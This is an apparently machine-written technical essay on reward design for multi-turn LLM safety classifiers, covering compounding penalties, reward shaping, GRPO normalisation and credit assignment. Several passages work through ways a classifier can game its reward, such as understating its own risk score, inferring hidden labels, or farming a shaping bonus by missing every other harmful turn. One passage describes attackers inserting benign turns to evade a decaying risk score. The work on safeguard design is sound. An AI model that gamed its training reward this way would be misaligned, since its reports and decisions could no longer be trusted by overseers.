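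The prompted model is Llama 3.3 70B on the first three tasks and GPT-4o mini on the last. A larger Qwen model scored 0.828 on multi-turn attacks but almost 0 on adaptive ones. The page lists only 36 episodes in total, so these scores may be quite noisy.

The scores show that multi-turn tasks are harder for prompted models, and that refusing everything is a poor strategy even though misses carry a larger penalty. But Guardrail Arena's compounding penalties remain untested, because none of the listed agents learned from the reward and there is no version without compounding for comparison.

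### How compounding changes the best decision

Each miss in the example conversation adds 1 point to the penalty for every later miss. If the current score is $s$ and the classifier goes on to miss $k$ more turns, refusing a harmful turn is worth

$$3 + 2s + k$$

For turn 2 on Path A, $s = 0$ and $k = 2$, which gives the 5-point gap between Paths A and B. As the classifier improves, both $s$ and $k$ approach zero and the value of a refusal falls back toward 3. Compounding therefore strengthens the signal mainly when the classifier misses often.

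Compounding also changes how certain of harm the classifier should be before it refuses. Counting only the current turn, a miss costs $2(1+s)$, and the threshold formula from the previous section gives

$$p^* = \frac{2}{5 + 2s}$$

The threshold falls from 0.40 at a score of 0 to 0.33 at 0.5 and 0.29 at 1. If the classifier is expected to miss $k$ later turns when the current one is harmful, the denominator becomes $5 + 2s + k$. With $k = 1$, the threshold is already 0.33 at the first harmful turn. A compounding penalty therefore changes the best policy, whereas the potential functions used in some reward shaping do not.

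Whether the classifier should become stricter as a conversation continues depends on how the damage from each further miss changes. A classifier that reads the history already assigns a higher probability to harm after two suspicious messages, so lowering the threshold as well can count the same evidence twice. A lower threshold makes sense if each further miss does more damage, as when the last piece of a recipe makes the earlier pieces usable. If the first answer gives away most of the harmful information, later misses do less damage and the penalty should shrink.

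### How quickly the penalties grow

The total penalty for $n$ misses under the example's rule is $2n + n(n-1)/2$. A designer might instead make each penalty 1.5 times the last, which gives almost the same penalties in a short conversation.

| Misses | No compounding | Example's linear rule | Each penalty 1.5 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 65 | 227 |
| 20 | 40 | 230 | about 13,300 |

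The last two columns would differ little in a four-turn test, but they would differ by a factor of almost 60 in an attack with 20 harmful turns. Designers should therefore check the rule on the longest conversation in the training data.

Compounding also makes returns noisier. If a classifier misses each of 20 harmful turns with probability 0.5, the standard deviation of its return is 6.7 without compounding, 28 with the linear rule and about 380 with the 1.5-times rule. In the last case, about half the variance comes from the 2% of episodes with 15 or more misses.

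A critic has to predict these returns, and trainers usually fit it by minimising squared error. Under the 1.5-times rule, a few episodes with very large penalties would dominate the fit, leaving the critic less accurate on ordinary conversations. Its predictions would also go out of date quickly, because a small drop in the miss rate greatly reduces the expected penalty. The linear rule causes much milder versions of both problems.

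### GRPO and compounding

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes much of the intended effect. Without compounding, Paths A, B and C have returns of −5, −2 and 4.

| | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage with compounding | −1.15 | −0.14 | +1.29 |
| Advantage without compounding | −1.07 | −0.27 | +1.34 |

Compounding raises Path A's total penalty for misses from 6 to 9 points but changes its advantage by only 0.08. Path B, which misses two harmful turns, receives a less negative advantage than before because Path A now scores so much worse.

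This distortion grows with the length of the conversation. Take 20 harmful turns and a group of three paths that miss all of them, half of them and none of them:

| Penalty rule | Misses 20 | Misses 10 | Misses none |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compounding | −1.22 | 0.00 | +1.22 |
| Linear | −1.35 | +0.32 | +1.03 |
| Each penalty 1.5 times the last | −1.41 | +0.69 | +0.73 |

Under the steepest rule, missing half of the attack earns nearly the same advantage as catching all of it. A designer who chose this rule to prevent misses would end up rewarding a classifier that misses 10 harmful turns. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation would preserve the sizes of the penalties but also restore their high variance. Moderate penalties avoid both problems.

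### Who can see the score

If neither the classifier nor the critic receives the risk score as input, the same decision on the same text can get different penalties that their inputs don't fully explain. In the example, the penalty for a miss at turn 4 is 2, 3 or 4 points, depending on whether turns 2 and 3 were misses. The classifier can partly infer this from the earlier messages, but its input doesn't include the annotators' labels for them.

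Showing the classifier a score computed from the true labels creates a worse problem. The score rises only after a miss, so a classifier that sees 0.5 at turn 3 can infer that turn 2 was harmful. Suppose every training conversation either is entirely benign or follows the example. Without reading the text, a classifier could allow the first two turns, then refuse the rest if the score is above 0. It would earn 4 points on a benign conversation and $1 - 2 + 1 + 1 = 1$ on an attack. In deployment there are no labels to raise the score, so the same classifier would allow the whole attack and earn −8 under the training rules.

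*SecureAI-Guard*, the hobby project that simulates a security assistant, has a similar leak. It shows the assistant a running level of user trust, which false alarms reduce, so a drop after a block reveals that the message was harmless. This leak is more defensible because real users complain about false blocks, so some of the signal would exist in deployment, whereas attackers don't report the messages that got through.

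Alternatively, the classifier could write its own risk score, which would be available in deployment. But if that score multiplies the penalty, the classifier can increase its return by keeping the score low. Writing 0 at every turn would improve Path A's return from −8 to −5 without changing any decisions.

Adding the Brier penalty from the previous section doesn't fully remove this incentive. Suppose a miss costs $2(1+c)$, where $c$ is the probability of harm that the classifier writes for the turn, and the Brier penalty has weight $w$. For a turn that the classifier is going to allow and whose true probability of harm is $a$, its best report is

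$$c = a\Big(1 - \frac{1}{w}\Big)$$

With $w = 1$, the classifier outputs a risk score of 0, and with $w = 10$ it still understates the risk by 10%. The classifier's penalty in the reward should therefore never depend on a number that the classifier controls.

It is safer to compute penalties from the labels, hide the score from the classifier, and give it to the critic as an input. The critic can use training labels because it isn't needed in deployment. Its baseline still leaves the average update unchanged because the classifier chooses its action from the text alone. The critic can then predict the penalties, although the trainer still has to trace later penalties back to the decisions that raised them. GRPO can't use this arrangement because it has no critic.

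### Caps and decay

Capping the score is the easiest way to control the growth. If the score in the example can't exceed 1, the penalty for a single miss never exceeds 4 points and the current-turn threshold never falls below 0.29. The total penalty for twenty misses is then 77 points instead of 230.

Decay also limits the growth. Suppose the score halves at every turn, and a miss then adds 0.5. During an unbroken run of misses, the score approaches 1, and the penalties for 20 misses total 76 points. After a single miss and three correct decisions, the score is down to 0.06, while a capped score would still be 0.5.

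Letting a risk score decay is reasonable when the danger fades, as with a user who was briefly angry. It works badly against decomposition attacks because a user who has received two parts of a recipe still has them ten turns later. Mishra and colleagues suggest decay to limit memory use in long sessions, but they also point out that an attacker can insert benign turns and wait for the score to fall. A cap is therefore better than decay for harm that accumulates.

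### Constrained reinforcement learning

Instead of choosing a penalty, a designer can set a limit on misses and let training find the penalty that enforces it. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the reward $R$ separate from a cost $C$ and asks for the highest expected reward with an expected cost of at most $d$. The Lagrangian method turns this into

$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \mu\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - d\big)$$

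The trainer raises the multiplier $\mu$ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. For a safety classifier, the reward $R$ could be +1 for allowing a benign turn and −1 for a false block, and the cost $C$ could count misses. The classifier should then refuse when the probability of harm exceeds $2/(2+\mu)$, which is 0.4 at $\mu = 3$.

The penalty $\mu$ also grows with past misses, but it depends on their average over many conversations and is the same at every turn. The classifier needs no running score, so there is no leakage. But with GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation can cancel $\mu$ just as it cancels a fixed miss penalty, so the trainer could keep raising $\mu$ without any effect.

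An average limit can also hide bad conversations. A limit of 0.1 misses per conversation allows one miss in every tenth conversation, but also ten misses in every hundredth. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, observed this kind of failure on a simulated double pendulum. Two standard methods met the safety limit on average by staying well under it from some starting positions and exceeding it from others.

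Sauté RL instead gives each episode a budget and includes the remaining amount in the state. With costs $l_t$ and no discounting, the budget $z_t$ follows

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - l_t$$

Rewards are normal while $z_t \ge 0$. Once the agent overspends the budget, it receives a fixed penalty $n$ every turn, whatever it does. Sootla and colleagues prove that with an infinite penalty, an optimal policy with a finite cost stays within the budget with probability 1. They trained with finite penalties and evaluated each method on 100 trajectories for each of five random seeds. On a pendulum task, the Sauté versions of PPO and two other algorithms stayed within the budget on every trajectory, while the Lagrangian versions sometimes exceeded it. On a harder robot navigation task, a few Sauté trajectories also exceeded the budget, and average task performance was lower than with the Lagrangian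 method.

In the double pendulum ablation, removing the budget from the state made the agent too cautious, so it left much of the budget unused and performed worse at the task. Removing it made little difference on a simpler pendulum with similar starting positions. Raising the penalty $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more bad trajectories, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. A penalty that compounds under the 1.5-times rule approaches that range by its twentieth step, when it is about 4,400.

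Later work addresses some of the method's limits. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) gradually changes the budget to reduce violations during training. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) combines a safety state with state-dependent penalties and an adaptive multiplier, which is close to a compounding penalty whose size is set automatically.

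However, Sauté RL transfers poorly to a budget of misses, because a deployed classifier can't count the attacks it failed to notice the way a robot can measure how close it is to a forbidden angle. A guarantee with probability 1 is also too strict when intent is hidden. Almost any message has some small chance of being harmful, so a classifier with no misses left in its budget would have to refuse almost everything.

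The fixed penalty also gives refusing and allowing the same reward once the classifier has exceeded its budget, so it learns nothing from the rest of the conversation. Ending the episode at that point, as SecureAI-Guard does when user trust reaches 0, can reward failure. On Path A, the classifier would score 7 points higher if the episode stopped after the first miss.

A budget works better for something the classifier can observe, such as its own escalations. If human reviewers can handle two cases per conversation, the state can include the number of escalations left, during both training and deployment, and the classifier can learn to save them for the most doubtful turns. Sootla and colleagues also trained a single policy on randomly drawn budgets, and it stayed within different budgets when they changed the starting value. An operator could use the same approach to match escalations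 to available staff without retraining.

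## Reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Extra rewards meant to speed up training can change what an agent learns to do. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned rewards on the part of each circle that led toward the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

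Klassen (2016) quotes this account in lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, and simplifies the problem to a short row of positions. The agent loses 1 point per step, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns an extra 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough earns more than one that finishes. Subtracting an extra 3 points for each backward step removes this gain, because the round trip then loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

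A safety classifier could exploit a bonus for lowering a risk score in the same way. Suppose the score starts at 0, rises by 0.5 after a miss, and falls by 0.5 after a correct refusal, but never below 0. The classifier loses a fixed 2 points for each miss and earns 1 point for each correct refusal, and the designer adds a bonus of 4 whenever the score falls. Over two harmful turns, two refusals earn 2 points, while a miss followed by a refusal earns −2 + 1 + 4 = 3. A classifier that misses every other harmful turn would therefore earn more than one that misses none.

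### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a function that assigns a number to every state, and adds the discounted change in potential to each reward:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t)$$

Their theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

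To prove this, add up the extra rewards from turn $t$ to the last turn $T$. Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(h_{k+1}) - \Phi(h_k)\big) = \gamma^{T-t+1}\,\Phi(h_{T+1}) - \Phi(h_t)$$

If the potential after the last turn is zero, the shaped return is $G'_t = G_t - \Phi(h_t)$. The classifier is already in state $h_t$ when it chooses its action, so shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action. The advantages, and therefore the best actions, stay the same. Klassen points out that every policy's value shifts in this way, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies.

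The final potential has to be zero because the classifier's decisions can affect which final state it reaches. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which trains reward models for robots, applies the same proof to tasks that continue forever, where the last term vanishes if the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. Conversations end, so whoever designs the reward has to set the final potential to zero.

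*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the conditions under which reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged for language-model agents, whose state is the whole history. The potential must be bounded and depend only on the history before the action, the shaping reward must use the same discount as the return, and the final potential must be zero. The potential can also use annotators' labels that the classifier never sees, because the classifier's next action can't change the current potential.

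Ng and colleagues also proved that only this form guarantees an unchanged best policy without further assumptions about the task. Any other extra reward makes a suboptimal policy look best for some transitions and original rewards. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular task. For example, raising a fixed miss penalty from 2 to 3 isn't potential-based, yet Path C remains the best path through the example conversation. The change affects only turns with a probability of harm between 0.33 and 0.40, so a test set without such turns wouldn't reveal it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. A designer who doesn't know how users will react to refusals needs the stronger guarantee that potentials provide.

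### Shaping the example conversation

In the example conversation, each miss has a fixed penalty of 2, and the potential is the negative of the running risk score. On Path A, which allows everything, the score is 0 before turns 1 and 2, 0.5 before turn 3 and 1 before turn 4. With a final potential of zero, the added terms are 0, −0.5, −0.5 and +1.0, which sum to zero. The table compares this with the compounding penalty, which multiplies the penalty for a miss by 1 plus the risk score.

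| Path and reward rule | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fixed penalty | +1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −5 |
| A, fixed penalty with shaping | +1 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1 | −5 |
| A, compounding penalty | +1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −8 |
| B, fixed penalty | +1 | +1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| B, fixed penalty with shaping | +1 | +1 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| B, compounding penalty | +1 | +1 | −2 | −3 | −3 |

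Path C has no misses, so it earns 4 under all three rules. Shaping changes when the classifier receives the penalties, while compounding changes their total. The threshold for refusing therefore stays at 0.40 throughout the conversation under shaping, but under compounding it falls as the risk score rises.

After the two misses in Path A, the classifier receives the +1.0 at turn 4 whether it misses again or refuses, so the term favours neither action. A designer who mistook it for a reward for the third miss might skip the reset to zero. The final potential would then stay at −1.5, the term at turn 4 would be −0.5 instead of +1.0, and the added terms would sum to −1.5. Each miss would permanently reduce the total reward by an extra 0.5, which would lower the threshold to 0.36.

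The same error occurs if the trainer treats each stored turn as a separate classification problem and uses only the reward for that turn. A miss at turn 2 then carries a penalty of 2.5, and the return for that decision omits the compensating term at turn 4. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy only if the trainer includes later rewards in the return for each decision.

A compounding penalty makes sense if a third miss in one conversation does more damage than a first miss in another. If the existing rewards already reflect the right preferences but the classifier is slow to learn from them, shaping is the better fit. The extra penalty belongs in the main reward if it should still influence the classifier once it has finished learning. A designer can also combine the two, since adding shaping to the compounding penalty leaves the returns at −8, −3 and 4.

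### When shaping speeds up learning

Shaping helps policy-gradient training less than the larger immediate penalties suggest. REINFORCE multiplies each decision's update by the return from that turn onward, and shaping changes this return by $-\Phi(h_t)$, which is equivalent to subtracting a baseline of $\Phi(h_t)$. At turn 2 the potential is 0, so the return from there on Path A is −6 with or without shaping. The miss at turn 2 receives an extra −0.5 immediately, but later shaping terms cancel it in the return.

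Shaping helps more when the trainer gives extra weight to rewards that come soon, and when the potential predicts later outcomes. The ideal potential is the expected return under the best policy. As Klassen notes, this makes the optimal value of every state zero. The best action then has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action a negative one, so the agent needs to look only one turn ahead. In practice nobody knows this potential, but a rough estimate can help. For a grid world in which moves sometimes go the wrong way, Ng and colleagues based the potential on the distance to the goal divided by the agent's expected progress per step.

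With a compounding penalty, a more useful potential than minus the risk score is

$$\Phi = -2sm$$

where $s$ is the risk score and $m$ is the expected number of misses still to come. This estimates how much the current score will add to later penalties. If the classifier refuses each harmful turn with probability 0.5, then $m = 1$ at turn 3. A miss at turn 2 raises $s$ to 0.5 and lowers the potential by 1, so it earns −3 immediately instead of −2.

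In the earlier example, a critic without access to the risk score shrank the advantages at turn 2 from ±2 to ±1.5 when $\lambda = 0$. With this potential, the advantages return to ±2 because shaping assigns the extra penalties to the miss that caused them. The potential becomes less accurate as the classifier improves, but an inaccurate potential doesn't change the best policy.

Shaping can also turn a final reward into feedback at each turn. Suppose the classifier earns 1 at the end if it made no errors and 0 otherwise. Let the potential be 1 until the first error, 0 afterwards, and 0 once the conversation ends. The classifier then earns −1 at turn 2 on Path A and −1 at turn 3 on Path B, with 0 at every other turn. On Path C it earns 0 throughout, because the final reward of 1 cancels the fall in potential. The shaped reward now identifies the first error on Paths A and B, but their returns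 are still equal, because shaping can't favor Path B when the final reward is the same for both.

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) uses a similar reward for a model that searches for evidence. After each search, a second model answers the question from the evidence gathered so far, and the reward for the search is the change in the answer's score. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final score minus the initial score. Potential-based shaping of the final reward would produce the same rewards, with the intermediate score as the potential. The faster feedback takes a lot of computation because the method needs an extra answer and an extra evaluation at every turn.

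### Initial values and generalized advantage estimation

For some algorithms, shaping is equivalent to changing the agent's initial estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents trained with Q-learning, which stores an estimated value $Q(s,a)$ for every action in every state. One agent receives shaping rewards, and the other instead starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to each of its estimates.

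If both agents have the same experiences, they make the same updates. Suppose all the first agent's estimates start at 0 and it misses turn 2 under the fixed penalty, with minus the risk score as the potential. Its error is the reward of −2 plus a shaping reward of −0.5, or −2.5. The second agent receives only −2, but its estimate for the next state starts at −0.5, so its error is also −2.5. Wiewiora proves by induction that the updates remain equal throughout training. The two agents' estimates differ by $\Phi(s)$ for every action in a state, so the agents also choose actions with the same probabilities if those probabilities depend only on the differences between an agent's estimates for different actions.

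Shaping therefore gives a Q-learning agent a head start that further experience can correct. But a poor potential can delay learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that an agent whose initial estimates are too low may take exponentially long to find a goal, while optimistic estimates avoid this in deterministic environments. The equivalence applies to algorithms that store value estimates in a table. A language-model classifier trained with PPO has no such table, so changing the critic's initial predictions wouldn't reproduce shaping exactly.

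Generalized advantage estimation connects PPO more closely to shaping. Each temporal-difference error it sums is the original reward with potential-based shaping, using the critic's prediction $V$ as the potential. The advantage estimate is the sum of these shaped rewards, discounted by $\gamma\lambda$ instead of $\gamma$. The exact critic's error of +2 at turn 2 of Path B is therefore a shaped reward that the correct refusal receives immediately.

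This interpretation also explains why a small $\lambda$ can introduce bias. The theorem requires the shaping reward and the return to use the same discount. When $\lambda < 1$, the discounts differ, so errors in the critic's predictions remain in the advantages. Under this interpretation, PPO already uses a learned potential, so a hand-designed potential is most useful when it contains information that the critic lacks.

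### Reference models and learned potentials

The 1999 theorem does not cover training with a KL penalty toward a reference model, but its proof extends to that case. Shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the starting potential and leaves the KL penalty unchanged. If all policies start from the same conversations, the policy with the best balance between reward and KL penalty stays the same. That policy may still differ from the one that earns the most reward, and shaping does not reduce that difference.

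*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) learns a potential-based shaping function for this kind of training and cites the theorem as a guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The guarantee holds only if the potential is zero at the end of the response. Otherwise, a score for the finished text remains in the return and acts as a second reward model.

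Researchers also use "reward shaping" more loosely for language models. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), for example, counts rewards for response length as reward shaping. A penalty for long answers changes the total reward and so can change the best policy. The survey also warns that every added component gives the model something new to exploit, which is a good reason to treat such a reward as part of the objective and test it accordingly.

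### Group normalisation

With GRPO, the effect of shaping depends on what the trainer normalises. If each conversation has a single return, potential-based shaping subtracts the same starting potential from every return in the group. The group mean falls by the same amount and the standard deviation stays the same, so the advantages don't change and shaping neither harms learning nor speeds it up.

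Normalising the reward for each turn separately is riskier. Suppose a group contains only Paths A and B, and the final reward is 0 for both because each contains an error. The shaping terms from minus the risk score are then the only rewards. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 0.5, which gives these advantages if the trainer uses each turn's own reward:

| Path | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
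|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The third miss on Path A receives the largest positive advantage in the group. A refusal at that point would also have received +2, so the effect would average out over enough samples, but it adds a lot of noise. Making the shaping reward 100 times smaller wouldn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation restores the same advantages.

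Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found that this kind of amplification can ruin training. The agents were Qwen3 models performing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Completing a task earned 10 points and failing earned 0. At each step the agent also predicted its next observation, and the prediction was scored from 0 to 1. The shaping reward was 0.1 times the change in that score, so it could alter an episode's return by at most 0.1 points.

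The trainer normalised each step's reward against all the steps in the group. When every attempt at a task failed, dividing by the standard deviation magnified tiny differences in prediction rewards. The agents moved toward situations that were easy to predict, which led to more failures and strengthened the effect. Prediction accuracy approached 100% while task success fell to almost zero. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's average success over the last six evaluations during training.

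| Training | Task success (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no shaping | 49.5 |
| Standard GRPO with shaping | 1.0 |
| Same, discarding groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6 |
| No division by standard deviation, with shaping | 51.6 |
| No division by standard deviation, no shaping | 52.6 |

Reducing the shaping coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse, as the algebra predicts. Removing the division prevented it, but training with the shaping reward was still no better than training without it.

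These experiments don't contradict the theorem, which requires a potential that doesn't depend on the policy. Here the agent's own predictions determined the potential, so the agent could raise it without making progress on the task. A risk score computed from fixed labels is harder to exploit, but it may still hurt performance. When Wang tried random potentials that the agent couldn't control, with the same variance per step, success fell to 23.4%. Most of the comparisons use a single training run, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the fall from about 50% to 1% is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation.

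Normalisation can also cancel a bonus's effect. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that giving every correct answer in a group the same extra reward leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, because the bonus only rescales the gap between correct and incorrect answers, and normalisation removes that rescaling. Designers who add shaping to GRPO should therefore check the advantages after normalisation, especially in groups where every attempt fails.

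## Assigning credit to individual turns

If the trainer assigns Path A's return of −8 to every turn, the correct decision at turn 1 receives the same −8 as the three misses.

The table compares three simple rules with the true advantage of each decision, for a classifier that refuses every turn with probability 0.5.

| Credit for the decision | Path A, turn 1 (correct) | Path A, turn 2 (miss) | Path B, turn 2 (correct refusal) |
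|---|---|---|---|
| Whole return | −8 | −8 | −3 |
| Rewards from this turn onward | −8 | −9 | −4 |
| This turn's reward only | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| True advantage | +1 | −2 | +2 |

If we count only the current turn's reward, every decision gets credit with the right sign, but that credit leaves out the later damage from a miss. Refusing turn 2 then looks 3 points better than missing it, when the true difference is 4.

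### Whole returns, later rewards and current rewards

Broadcasting the return to every turn requires only one number per episode. The update is correct on average but very noisy. At turn 1, allowing earns 2 points more than refusing, while the total reward from the three later turns has a standard deviation of 3.5. The trainer needs about 24 episodes of each decision before the 2-point difference is twice its standard error. If 20 harmful turns follow instead of three, it needs about 1,600 of each.

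Reward-to-go credits each turn only with rewards from that turn onward, which reduces noise most for late turns. Turn 1 has no earlier rewards to exclude, so its credit is as noisy as when the episode's total reward is broadcast to every turn. If the only reward is an undiscounted one at the end of the episode, the two methods are identical.

Counting only the current turn's reward removes the noise from later turns, but it requires a reward at every turn and ignores delayed effects. It is unbiased on a stored log with fixed penalties, but becomes biased if penalties compound or users react to refusals. A critic with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 is a compromise, though its quality depends on how well the critic predicts rewards over the rest of the conversation.

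### Replaying a conversation from an intermediate turn

VinePPO (2024) estimates the value of an intermediate state by having the current policy finish the episode from that state several times and averaging the returns. This average replaces the critic's prediction. After a refusal at turn 2 of the example, the total reward from the last two turns has a mean of −1.25 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so an average over nine continuations would have a standard error of about 0.8.

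The number of extra decisions this sampling requires grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. Sampling nine continuations from each intermediate state takes 54 extra decisions in a four-turn conversation and 1,710 in a 20-turn one. In *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that this kind of sampling takes 8 to 10 times as many samples.

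Training a classifier on stored logs can often avoid this extra computation, because the messages and labels are fixed and only the risk score depends on earlier decisions. If the classifier gives its verdict directly, one pass over each turn gives the probability that it refuses there. The trainer can then work backward from the last turn and calculate the exact expected return for every possible risk score. A 20-turn conversation has only 210 combinations of turn and score. If the classifier reasons before its verdict, the trainer has to estimate the probability of refusing by sampling.

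Live conversations are harder to replay because their text isn't the whole state. Zhang proves that comparing two actions from a restored state gives an unbiased estimate of their difference, provided that both branches start from the same effective state and have the same later policy, reward and sources of randomness. For a simulated user, this means restoring the user's hidden goal along with the messages. A simulator that generates a new goal from the text at each replay adds noise, and also adds bias if the new goals are more harmful or less harmful than the original users' goals.

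GiGPO (2025) avoids extra sampling by finding steps in different episodes that share a state and comparing the returns that followed. Wang and colleagues describe it as grouping identical or similar states in finite environments. The method suits stored conversations because every sample of the same log contains the same text at turn 2. From that turn onward, Paths A, B and C return −9, −4 and +3. Subtracting the mean from each return gives credits of −5.67, −0.67 and +6.33.

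Path B's correct refusal still receives a slightly negative value, as it did under GRPO with per-turn rewards. Matching the text alone also isn't enough at turn 3, because the paths have different risk scores. In live conversations, exact matches become rare after the first message, so the trainer has to decide which texts are similar enough to group, but nearly identical messages can require opposite decisions.

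### Learned turn rewards

When only a final reward is available, a second model can learn how to divide it among the turns. Wang and colleagues' method, ITPO, trains a language model $\pi_\phi$ for this purpose and compares it with a fixed reference model. The reward for turn $k$ is the sum over its tokens $y_{k,i}$ of

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{k,i} \mid \text{preceding text})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{k,i} \mid \text{preceding text})}$$

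The trainer sums these rewards over the conversation, applies the logistic function to the sum, and trains the result to match the final reward, which lies between 0 and 1, with a cross-entropy loss. This requires no labels for individual turns. iStar (2025) uses a similar idea for agents and learns its step rewards by comparing better and worse episodes.

ITPO adds up the token values within each turn because individual token values are noisy. In a tutoring task, the ranking of turns settled early in training, while the values of individual tokens kept fluctuating. A safety classifier that outputs a one-word verdict would gain little from this summing, since each turn has very few tokens.

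A normalised version, Norm-ITPO, converts the learned turn rewards into positive weights that sum to 1, then multiplies them by the final reward, which must never be negative. Suppose the learned rewards on Path B are +1 for each of the two correct decisions and −1 for each of the two misses. With a temperature of 1, each correct decision gets a weight of 0.44 and each miss gets 0.06. Multiplying by the return of −3 gives the correct refusal −1.32 and the first miss −0.18, so the refusal is penalised about seven times as heavily. Rescaling returns from their possible range of −10 to 4 onto 0 to 1 fixes this, giving the refusal 0.22 and the miss 0.03.

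Wang and colleagues tested the methods on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that talks to a simulated user. The table shows accuracy in mathematics tutoring, overlap with a target document in writing, and a judge's diagnosis score in medical consultations. Every row except the critic's uses RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other samples in the group without dividing by the standard deviation.

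| Credit assignment | Tutoring | Writing | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, final reward | 26.8 | 40.6 | 58.4 |
| Final reward broadcast to all turns | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Final reward divided at random | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Final reward divided by a judge model | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| Learned token rewards | 29.8 | 41.0 | 61.4 |
| ITPO | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| Norm-ITPO | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

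Dividing the reward at random did about as well as broadcasting it, so rewarding each turn separately isn't useful unless the division is informative. Norm-ITPO did best on all three tasks, beating broadcasting by 3.4 to 7.5 points. Each task collection has only 500 to 550 items, so the smaller differences between methods may be noise.

Three people also marked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations. Norm-ITPO's learned rewards matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance. Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model, matched 58. These results suggest the learned rewards identify good responses reasonably well, but a good response isn't necessarily the one that changed the outcome.

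### From scores to credit

Even a reliable score at every turn may not show what each turn contributed. *TCPO* (Liao, Chen and Tang, 2026) distinguishes between a score, which measures the current output, and credit, which measures what the current turn changed. In the paper, models revise an answer over several turns, and an automatic checker scores each version from 0 to 1. A model that repeats an already correct answer gets a full score for a turn that added nothing.

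TCPO starts by comparing each score $s_k$ with $m_k$, the best score from any earlier turn. An improvement earns credit in proportion to $s_k - m_k$. Once the model has succeeded, matching the best earlier score earns a small reward, and falling below it is penalized. The table shows a hypothetical sequence of scores.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
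| Change from the previous turn | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Improvement on the best earlier score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Turn 3 didn't improve the answer, but it may have made the success at turn 4 possible. For such turns, TCPO takes the best score reached later and subtracts the average for comparable turns in other attempts at the same problem. If the best later score is 1 and those other attempts later reached 0.7 on average, turn 3 gets a credit of 0.3. This can still give a turn credit for a correction that the model would have made anyway.

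To check the most doubtful cases, TCPO selects turns where the model gave its output low probability, up to 5 or 10 per problem depending on the task. For each one, it samples eight alternative outputs from the same history and compares their immediate scores with the original's. If all nine scores are the same, the comparison is uninformative and TCPO keeps the estimate based on later scores.

The table shows the share of problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved, at any turn, in at least one of eight attempts.

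| Credit signal | MATH-500 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for the whole attempt | 56.6 | 27.9 |
| Score at each turn | 59.0 | 30.3 |
| Change from the previous score | 59.8 | 30.4 |
| Comparison with the best earlier score | 62.2 | 31.5 |
| Same, with credit for later success | 63.4 | 31.7 |
| Full TCPO | 65.2 | 32.2 |

On the mathematics problems, scoring each turn added 2.4 points, and converting those scores into credit added another 6.2. On the programming problems, the conversion added 1.9 points. With 500 mathematics problems, a result near 60% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the two separate gains are less certain than the overall gain.

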